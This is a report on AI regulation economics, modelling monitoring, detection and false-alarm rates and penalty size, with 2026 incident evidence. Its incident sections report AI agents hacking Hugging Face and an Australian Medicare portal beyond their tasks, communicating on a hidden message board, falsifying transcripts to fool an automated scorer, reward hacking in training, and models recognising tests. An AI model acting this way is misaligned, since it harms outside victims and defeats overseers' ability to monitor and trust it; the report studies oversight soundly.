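# Can regulators tell careful AI developers from careless ones, and do heavier penalties help?

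## The problem: monitoring, carelessness and penalties

AI safety laws require the companies that build AI systems to do certain work, such as assessing how a model could be misused and reporting serious incidents. This work takes money and time, and most of it happens inside the company. A government therefore needs a way to find out which companies have done it (monitoring) and a way to punish those that have not (penalties). Economists have written about these two tools since the eighteenth century, mostly in relation to crime, tax and pollution. Their use on AI developers is recent. A California law on the most advanced models took effect on 1 January 2026. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the European Commission's AI Office gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose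 models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines.

Monitoring is expensive and reaches only part of what a developer does, whereas a legislature can easily raise a fine. Whether a heavy penalty can substitute for weak monitoring depends on why the monitoring is weak.

### Who sees what

AI regulation involves four parties. A *developer* builds an AI system and decides whether to follow the rules. A *regulator* checks and enforces compliance; it may be a public body or a private audit firm to which a government has delegated the job. *Users*, who may be individuals or companies, decide whether to rely on the system. The *government* either sets up and funds the regulator or licenses it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the first three. The model gives the regulator interests of its own, because checking costs money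 and a regulator can cut corners just as a developer can.

A developer knows nearly everything about its own conduct, but the regulator has to rely on what the developer hands over, what the regulator's own tests find and what other people report. The AI Office, for example, sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office can threaten fines for misleading answers and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. Engineers and contractors can also write to the Office anonymously.

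Users know even less. They can watch how the product behaves and read the press and what the developer publishes. Under the Californian law, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model on their websites, but they send their summaries of catastrophic risk from models in internal use to a state emergency office, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The government sees the regulator's budget and its list of cases, but a short list could mean either that the industry is behaving well or that nobody looked for violations.

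### Careless conduct and harmful outcomes

Here, a *careful developer* is one that does the required safety work, and a *careless developer* is one that skips it. The *cost of care*, written *c*, is what a developer saves by skipping the work, including the time it would have lost to its rivals. Economically, this saving is a gain from breaking the rules, even though the developer only keeps what it would otherwise have spent. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) likewise counts the saving from not buying pollution-control equipment as a gain from breaking the law.

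Neither definition includes harm, so a developer can carelessly release models for years without an accident, or have one in its first month despite being careful. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Everyone could see the intrusion. It is evidence about whether the developer had already done all the safety work that a given law demands, and a reason to investigate, but it does not settle the question.

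A legislature can penalize either careless conduct or the harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can fine the firm for using the tank, or wait and fine it if the tank ruptures. In principle, the two rules can deter equally well. The fine for the conduct can be smaller, because the expected harm from a substandard tank is less than the harm from an actual spill. That matters when the harm could exceed the firm's assets. Economists call a party *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay a penalty in full, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. But a spill is sometimes much easier to detect than a substandard tank, and its cost easier to calculate.

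The case for penalising conduct is therefore strongest where the possible harm is enormous, and lawmakers have written AI laws largely with such harms in mind. But regulators find it hard to observe developers' conduct.

### Two ways for monitoring to fail

Three quantities describe how well a regulator sees conduct. The *inspection probability*, *q*, is the chance that the regulator examines a developer's conduct at all. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the chance that it finds a careless developer in breach once it has examined it. The *false-alarm rate*, *a*, is the chance that it wrongly finds a careful developer in breach, again once it has examined it. Take 100 careful developers and 100 careless ones, and three regulators with invented figures:

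| Regulator | Examined, out of each 100 | Careless developers found in breach | Careful developers found in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, accurate checks (*q* = 50%, *d* = 80%, *a* = 10%) | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Rare, accurate checks (*q* = 10%, *d* = 80%, *a* = 10%) | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Frequent, uninformative checks (*q* = 50%, *d* = 40%, *a* = 40%) | 50 | 20 | 20 |

When checks are rare but accurate, 92 of the 100 careless developers escape a penalty. That is a bad result, but eight of the regulator's nine findings of breach are correct, the same proportion as under frequent checks. If the penalty is also made five times as large, careless and careful developers alike face a fifth of the risk of a fine five times the size, so each group's expected fine is the same as under frequent checks.

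Heavier penalties give developers no more reason to take care when checks are uninformative. Suppose that careful and careless developers submit similar documents, and that the regulator's 40 findings come from missed deadlines and badly kept files, which are equally common in both groups. Each group then receives 20 findings, so a developer that paid for care is as likely to be penalised as one that did not. However large the penalty, the careless developer is still better off by *c*, the cost of care. The same is true if the inspector passes everybody, because neither group is ever penalised.

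*Discrimination* here means how well findings of breach separate careless developers from careful ones. This report measures it in two ways. The gap, *d* minus *a*, determines how much a developer improves its own prospects by taking care. It is 70 percentage points for the two accurate regulators and zero for the third. The ratio, *d*/*a*, determines how much an onlooker learns from a finding of breach. It is 8 for the accurate regulators and 1 for the third. Developers are *indistinguishable* when their monitoring record is the same whether or not they took care, so that *d* equals *a*.

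Most real inspection presumably falls in between, with *d* slightly or well above *a*. A larger penalty then gives developers more reason to be careful, but some of the penalties still fall on careful developers.

A user who looks only at whether a developer has a clean record can hardly tell whether checks are rare or uninformative. With rare checks, 92 of the careless developers and 99 of the careful ones have clean records. With uninformative checks, 80 of each do. In both cases a clean record gives users almost no reason to trust a developer, even though a larger fine would repair developers' incentives only when the problem is rare checks.

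### Developers that look alike, and regulators that look alike

Users and governments have to judge regulators, and they may likewise be unable to tell a diligent one from a lax one. In this report, regulators are *indistinguishable* when their funding and reputation are the same whether or not they enforce.

Alalawi and colleagues concluded that if regulators who do their job "cannot be distinguished" from those who cut corners, no penalty for careless developers, however severe, can produce the state governments want, in which developers build trustworthy systems and users trust them. In their model, a regulator that enforces the rules identifies and punishes careless developers. But enforcing leaves the regulator worse off, so regulators stop doing it, and the penalties don't deter developers because nobody imposes them.

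The two problems can occur separately. A regulator may have excellent tests but no reason to run them, or it may be motivated and well funded but have tests that don't show whether a developer was careful. Better tests would not give the first regulator a reason to use them, and rewarding the second for diligence might only lead to more uninformative checks. It is also unclear how users would learn which kind of regulator they are dealing with. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), a follow-up to the same model, notes that the earlier work left this question unanswered and adds journalists and other commentators as a possible source of the information.

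### Becker's proposal

In 1789, Jeremy Bentham set out much of the argument that severe penalties can replace monitoring, and the economist Gary Becker formalised it in 1968. Becker's essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals may have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

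For a developer the calculation is short. Let the *penalty*, *F*, be the loss that follows a finding of breach, whether it takes the form of a fine, damages or exclusion from the market. (The last may be the one that companies fear most. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, whom Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes, thinks that an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt more than a one-time fine.) Carelessness saves *c* for certain and costs *F* with probability *q* × *d*. If no careful developer is ever wrongly found in breach, care is the better choice whenever

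*q* × *d* × *F* > *c*.

Suppose that care costs a developer $10 million. If the regulator catches 40 in every 100 careless developers, any penalty above $25 million makes carelessness more expensive than care on average. If it catches 8 in 100, the penalty has to exceed $125 million, and if it catches one in 1,000, it has to exceed $10 billion. Only the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught matters to a *risk-neutral* developer, meaning one that cares about its average loss and not about whether that average comes from a likely small loss or an unlikely large one.

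Becker then asked which combination of probability and penalty society should choose. Catching and convicting offenders takes the work of police, judges and juries, while a fine uses almost no resources because it only moves money from one party to another. If offenders are risk-neutral, society can lower the probability of conviction, raise the fine in proportion, and deter the same number of offences while spending less on enforcement. By this argument, society should continue until the probability is close to zero and the fine is very large. Becker thought the same reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicted criminals so harshly but caught rather few of them.

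Becker qualified the argument for combining a very small chance of punishment with a very severe penalty more than the usual summary of his work suggests. People with experience of the courts commonly hold that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and the statistics Becker cited on seven serious crimes mostly supported this view. In his framework, this means that offenders, on balance, like risk. The argument does not hold for such offenders, because a very small chance of a severe punishment deters them less than the average loss would suggest.

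Two more of Becker's assumptions matter for AI. His calculation includes the chance of convicting the guilty but not the chance of convicting the innocent, so it leaves out careful developers who are punished because regulators can't tell them from careless ones. He also assumed that society sets the probability of conviction and then keeps to it. In an *inspection game*, by contrast, the developer chooses whether to comply, an inspector chooses whether to pay for a check, and each choice depends on what the other is likely to do.

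### Why people disagree about AI

Becker's trade of less monitoring for heavier penalties looks attractive here because monitoring AI developers is so expensive. Alalawi and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to evaluate the largest models must compete with the developers for computing hardware and skilled staff. If a regulator can carry out only a few thorough investigations a year, a large penalty makes each one a stronger deterrent.

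Some people who favour the vigorous use of penalties also worry that companies will ignore a regulator that never fines anyone. Before the EU's powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission that the credibility of the whole regime depended on its using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

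*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) also gives this side formal support. It models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and can pay to check on it. Safe and widely used AI emerged when the penalty for unsafe systems exceeded the extra cost of safety and users could still afford to check at least occasionally. The second condition matters, and the paper states that regulation alone is not enough. However, the model has no regulator who might misjudge a developer. It includes the penalty in a careless developer's payoff when people use its product.

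Those who put monitoring first doubt that inspectors can yet tell good safety work from a good account of it. Without that ability, they argue, larger fines will frighten careful developers about as much as careless ones, and the money is better spent on better monitoring. California's law leans this way. According to Anthropic, as reported in La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a working group convened by the governor had recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The law relies mainly on disclosure, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. How much verification it provides for is debatable. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, had a section on third-party audits that the present law lacks. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said in February 2026 that such provisions could return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump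 Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Much of this disagreement is about facts. People who think inspectors would recognise carelessness if they looked have good reason to want large penalties, while those who think inspectors would miss it have good reason to want better inspection first. European enforcement began only in August 2026, so there is very little data for estimating *d* or *a* for AI developers, and for now both sides rely mostly on models and evidence from other industries.

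## What monitoring of AI developers can observe

Outsiders can learn how an AI developer behaves from its published documents, tests of its finished models, incident reports, and access to its internal records and staff. No published study appears to give a detection rate (*d*) or a false-alarm rate (*a*) for any of these sources. To measure *d*, a researcher would need a group of developers already known to be careless, and would count how many a given check exposed. Measuring *a* would take a similar group of careful developers. Nobody has such groups, and the industry is too small to supply them easily. Existing error figures cover narrower questions, such as whether two readers of the same document agree about what it promises.

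### Published documents

The largest developers publish a *safety framework*, which states what abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. When they release a model, they usually also publish a *system card*, which reports the tests they ran and the safeguards they built in. Reading these documents takes very little effort, and several groups of researchers have scored companies on them.

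*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 75% for substantial detail, and a promise that the company "will" do something earns more than a promise that it "may consider" it. Anthropic scored highest, at 34% overall. These grades measure how fully and firmly a company has written down its plans. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring what companies do. It splits companies' 2023 promises to the White House into yes-or-no questions that keep the promises' wording, and awards a point if public documents show that the company did what it promised.

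In both cases the company supplies the evidence. A developer that did the work but published nothing about it gets no point, which is a false alarm, while one that skimped on the work but described it convincingly gets the point, which is a miss. Narrow questions leave scorers less room to disagree about a document, but scorers who agree can still be wrong about the company.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is broader, combining technical risk assessment with governance and transparency. None of the nine companies it graded scored above a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). According to the index, leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have offered public reassurances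 that don't match their companies' commercial conduct, and stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for practice.

The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. By then OpenAI's agents had already got onto the internet without permission, and an internal team had seen some of it happen, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Scorers working from public documents could not have known this at the time.

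Companies also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of the twelve companies' frameworks, comparing the public versions with whatever each company had published to explain its changes. For 64% of the changes that mattered, somebody who read only the company's explanation would not learn both that a commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure drops to 30% if a change counts as disclosed whenever the explanation mentions that kind of commitment. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the companies were more likely to leave a weakening unexplained (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

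Zhu's study includes one of the few measurements of agreement in this field. An AI model did the first round of coding, Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries one by one, and three fresh runs of the same model coded everything again. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, the runs scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on whether a change was important, and between 0.76 and 0.80 on the harder question of whether the company had announced it. These scores show that the model is consistent, but it could still be wrong, because runs of the same model will tend to misread a clause in the same way, and nobody apart from Zhu coded the texts by hand.

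If a regulator judges developers by their own promises, a developer can lower its standard without announcing it and then meet the lower one. Such a change is weak evidence of carelessness, though, because a careful developer might drop a test that had turned out to be useless. Developers could at least make the changes easy to see. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its main framework since version 2.2, whereas xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

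Documents are most useful when a company visibly breaks its own written rule, such as by releasing a model without a test that its framework requires. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* uses a public log of policy changes and alleged violations to conclude that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. These are a watchdog's allegations, and most have not been independently checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment of whether developers follow their frameworks remains limited and that no standardised external audit exists.

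### Tests of the finished model

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside testers work on a version of the model that the developer makes available through an online interface before release. Some get a version with the safeguards switched off. Testers can measure, for example, how good the model is at breaking into computers, or how easily a user can talk it into helping with something dangerous.

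Regulators have to infer a developer's conduct from how its model performs on such tests. A model whose developer skipped its safety work ought to fail them more often than a careful developer's model, but how much more often is unknown. A developer that never assessed how people might misuse its model may still have a harmless one. A careful developer may have found a dangerous ability and restricted who can use the model, and a test without those restrictions would make the developer look less careful than it is.

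The inference gets weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of a company that tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks. Before testing, the company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is the kind that sometimes writes insecure code on purpose. If such an assistant misbehaves on 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested, it has less than a one in 20,000 chance of passing all 1,000, so a clean result is very strong evidence that the assistant is safe. But if the unsafe assistant recognises tests and behaves well in them, it always passes, as a safe one would, so a clean result leaves the odds even.

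Models can recognise to some extent when they are being tested. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model released in early 2025, correctly worked out that it was facing a test. They described models' scores at the time on benchmarks of this ability as non-trivial but not particularly impressive, and expected them to rise. Models have become much more capable since, so the 2025 results are weak evidence of how often current models recognise a test.

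METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case relied on the published description of the test, concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and did extensive research on how to falsify them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That figure measures tampering, not how often models recognise tests. Tampering matters for monitoring because inspectors may have to rely on the same transcripts.

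People can also fool a test on purpose. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less until it was over. Kovařík and colleagues also mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a firmware update that HP had timed to take effect months later. An AI developer can more simply deceive its auditors by choosing which model to show them. Brundage gives this example in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* and suggests paying whistleblowers to report such deception.

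A test may be faulty even without deception. The Hugging Face attack began during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. According to METR, some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents had also worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by cheating.

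OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the attack as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release, and ran it without the safeguards that it puts on its public models. Tests of finished products would not have caught this model. A regulator that tests only what developers sell will miss anything they do with a model before selling it, and anything they do with models they never sell.

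### Incident reports

A regulator may hear of an incident from the developer, the victim, an employee or an outsider who finds traces of it by chance. Other things being equal, a careless developer should have more incidents than a careful one. But the regulator counts reports, and the events of 2026 show how much these depend on who was looking.

OpenAI had several warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to its technical report, on or around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after a second alert, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a piece of its internal software. It shut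 the software down, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board was.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion. It told law enforcement and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July. The next day, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that the two companies were dealing with the same incident.

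By contrast, OpenAI itself found and reported the break-in at an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days later.

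Other cases came out that summer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for software developers. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). In the table, a dash marks an unknown date.

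| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When the victim or authorities learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face and law enforcement by 16 July; Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a review of past runs | Services Australia emailed on 10 September; Australian Signals Directorate told on 15 September; prime minister's office on 19 September | Late September |
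| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Anthropic | – | 30 July |
| Meta models and real-world systems | – | Meta | – | By 26 August |
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | – | Outside researchers | – | 4 September |

### Why a long list of incidents can mislead

Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents in a year, searches its records thoroughly, and finds and reports 8. A careless developer has 40 incidents but barely looks, and reports 4. Anyone who compares the two reports will think the careful developer is twice as dangerous. Reported counts mislead in this way whenever the difference in detection rates is proportionally larger than the difference in the number of incidents. Here the careful developer is eight times as likely to find an incident (80% against 10%), but the careless one has only four times as many.

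If a regulator treated five or more reports in a year as a breach, it would penalise the careful developer and clear the careless one, so its false-alarm rate would be higher than its detection rate. A larger penalty would make things worse, because developers could most easily avoid it by no longer looking for problems to report.

The Medicare case fits this argument fairly well. OpenAI found the intrusion because it had searched old runs for misbehaviour, and Services Australia learned of it from OpenAI's email twelve weeks after it happened. Without the search, OpenAI would have had fewer incidents on its public record. The same review found activity at three other Australian public bodies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

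A long list like OpenAI's can come from more searching or from more incidents, and in 2026 the company plausibly had both. It started the review after Hugging Face had caught its agents, and it concedes in its report that it could have responded earlier to some of the warnings.

Even a list of events that both sides accept can include events of very different severity. At Services Australia, the model ran commands on the server and retrieved internal files. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. A regulator that scored the two cases equally would misjudge the severity of at least one.

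Incident reports are more useful to a regulator if it checks who found each incident. Whether victims and other outsiders discover an incident does not depend on how hard the developer searched. If outsiders discover ten incidents and the developer had already reported eight of them, the developer probably finds most of what happens. If it had reported none, it is either failing to look for incidents or withholding what it finds. This method would overestimate the share the developer finds, because incidents that outsiders notice are presumably also easier for the developer to notice. It would also need far more cases than exist so far. Outsiders exposed two incidents in 2026, both involving OpenAI, which had reported neither beforehand. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew of it. In the wiki case, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks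 and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

Delay is another fairly direct sign of conduct. In the Medicare case, at least 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this to "validating and investigating the facts". Even a careful developer would want to be sure before telling a government that it had hacked it. But after that delay, the email still said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, whereas the company's statement at the end of September, as relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

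Reporting rules also affect which incidents are on record. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that thousands of agent posts on an abandoned wiki fit neither category cleanly. On 16 September, OpenAI published its own reporting framework with six cases. It left out the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had known about for over a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. A regulator relying on the September publication would therefore have missed the case that mattered most to the Australian government, even though OpenAI had not broken its own rules.

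Research on designing better reporting systems is at an early stage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) had to draw its lessons from nine other safety-critical industries.

### Access to records and staff

Inspectors inside the company can examine its safety work directly. In what Charnock and colleagues call an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee. They can examine the company's systems, read internal documents and logs, and interview staff. To judge how a developer supervises its own AI agents, for example, they would check whether its monitoring covers the agents' important actions, whether it reliably flags harmful ones, and whether anybody reviews the flags. At a careless developer, they might find gaps in the coverage or alerts that nobody had read. Neither problem would appear in a system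 card unless the company chose to include it.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. This is good evidence that an insider can find weaknesses that documents and product tests miss. It is weaker evidence of carelessness, because a company that invites an expert to attack its defences should expect the expert to find something. A regulator that treated every such finding as a breach would have the same problem as one that counted incident reports.

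The second assessment followed the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts in which the agents' reasoning was visible. Hugging Face had been able to tell from outside that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The investigators found that around 1,200 agents had used the board and around 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to want to understand how the scorer worked more than to steal the answers. The investigators also found that agents had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

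Most of this evidence concerns what the agents did, but a regulator needs to know what OpenAI did. METR's report covers some of that, including the impossible tasks, the missing check on how agents obtained their codes, and the shared software that let agents write to each other when OpenAI meant to isolate them. But the best evidence of the company's conduct, the series of warnings from May onwards, came from OpenAI's own report. The terms of METR's review excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned remedies, and METR did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

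Such an investigation should include training records because they can show where the behaviour came from. According to Axios, OpenAI found that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools did not work, and that it had sometimes rewarded them for doing so. In one example, an agent broke into the program it had been asked to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit. Product testers could not have seen this. METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

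The investigators had six days, which was long enough to find some mistakes. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then to provide a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. An inspector with one short visit and an uncooperative host would have been left with both the misreading and the gaps. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues add that they could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly.

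OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. METR says that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

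These limits exist partly because access was voluntary, and a law could change that. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control. They would let the developer remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information.

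Even with more access, monitors could still miss deliberate deception by a developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance, according to how much auditors take on trust. The first is the best of current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

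## When a larger penalty makes up for weak monitoring

Becker's calculation leaves out careful developers that a regulator punishes by mistake. Including them raises the penalty needed to deter carelessness, in some cases to a level that would also put careful developers out of business.

### When care pays

A careful developer pays *c* for the safety work. The regulator examines it with probability *q* and then wrongly finds it in breach with probability *a*, so on average the developer's costs come to

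*c* + *q* × *a* × *F*.

A careless developer saves *c* but runs a higher risk of a penalty. Its average cost is

*q* × *d* × *F*.

Care is at least as cheap as carelessness if the first amount is no larger than the second. Subtracting *q* × *a* × *F* from both gives the condition

*q* × (*d* − *a*) × *F* ≥ *c*.

The left side is the amount by which carelessness raises a developer's expected penalty, and the right side is what carelessness saves. If *d* equals *a*, the left side is zero however large *F* is, which is why no penalty works on indistinguishable developers. If *d* is larger than *a*, the smallest penalty that works is

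*F* = *c* / [*q* × (*d* − *a*)].

In the earlier example, where care costs $10 million and the regulator catches 8 in 100 careless developers, the penalty had to exceed $125 million. If that regulator examines one developer in ten and wrongly finds a breach in 10% of the careful developers it examines, the penalty has to be about $143 million.

Polinsky and Shavell derive the same condition with different symbols. A percentage point of false alarms weakens deterrence exactly as much as a percentage point of missed violations, because a developer that may be penalised even if it complies has less to lose by breaking the rules. They credit the economist Ivan Png with first emphasising this effect, in 1986. They also assume that a guilty party is more likely to be found liable than an innocent one, so their model excludes the case where regulators cannot tell careful developers from careless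 ones.

No design of fines and rewards can help when careful and careless AI developers leave the same record. This is true of a flat fine, and also of more elaborate schemes, such as fines that rise with the number of faults, or discounts and rewards for good results. In *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime*, Chakraborty and McAfee consider every possible schedule of payments that depends on what the regulator observes. Their main example is a driver whose speed the police measure inaccurately. If two patterns of driving produce the same distribution of measured speeds, the driver pays the same on average for either one under any schedule.

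Chakraborty and McAfee also prove that, for risk-neutral drivers, a suitable schedule exists whenever the measurements differ between all the patterns of behaviour that the regulator wants to charge differently. In principle, a regulator that finds 12% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones in breach therefore has enough information to make care worthwhile, but the penalty must be very large. They warn that courts are generally hostile to punishments out of proportion to the offence, and that large penalties give defendants more reason to contest the evidence.

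### What careful developers lose to false alarms

A careful developer loses *q* × *a* × *F* on average to mistaken penalties. If the legislature sets *F* at the smallest amount that makes care pay, this loss is

*q* × *a* × *c* / [*q* × (*d* − *a*)] = *c* × *a* / (*d* − *a*).

The inspection probability has cancelled out, because the lower risk of a penalty exactly offsets its larger size.

Suppose a developer makes a gross profit, *P*, of $100 million before paying for safety work or penalties, and care costs $20 million. The table compares three regulators, again with invented figures.

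| Regulator | Smallest sufficient penalty | Careful developer's average loss to false alarms | Its average profit after safety work and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, fairly accurate checks (*q* = 100%, *d* = 50%, *a* = 10%) | $50 million | $5 million | $75 million |
| Rare, fairly accurate checks (*q* = 10%, *d* = 50%, *a* = 10%) | $500 million | $5 million | $75 million |
| Frequent, barely informative checks (*q* = 100%, *d* = 12%, *a* = 10%) | $1,000 million | $100 million | −$20 million |

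A heavier penalty makes up for rare checks without raising the average cost to careful developers. When checks are barely informative, a large enough penalty still makes care cheaper than carelessness, but the careful developer has only $80 million left after paying for safety work and can expect to lose $100 million to false alarms, so it would do better to close.

Two requirements set the limits. For care to pay, *F* has to be at least *c* / [*q* × (*d* − *a*)]. For a careful developer to stay in business, its average loss to false alarms must not exceed the profit it has left after the safety work, *P* − *c*, so *F* can be at most (*P* − *c*) / (*q* × *a*). Some penalty meets both requirements only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one, which works out as

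*d*/*a* ≥ *P* / (*P* − *c*).

This condition doesn't include *q* or *F*, so if the ratio is too low, neither inspecting more often nor changing the fine helps. In the example, the ratio has to be at least 1.25. The fairly accurate regulators have a ratio of 5, so with frequent checks any penalty between $50 million and $800 million works. With barely informative checks, the ratio is 1.2 and no penalty works, because it would take at least $1,000 million to make care worthwhile and a careful developer could bear at most $800 million.

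Under those barely informative checks, a developer that follows its own interests will never choose care. If the penalty is below about $833 million, it makes the most money by skipping the work. Above that, it would lose money on average even by being careless, so it leaves the market. Between $800 million and $833 million, a careful developer makes a loss while a careless one still makes a small profit.

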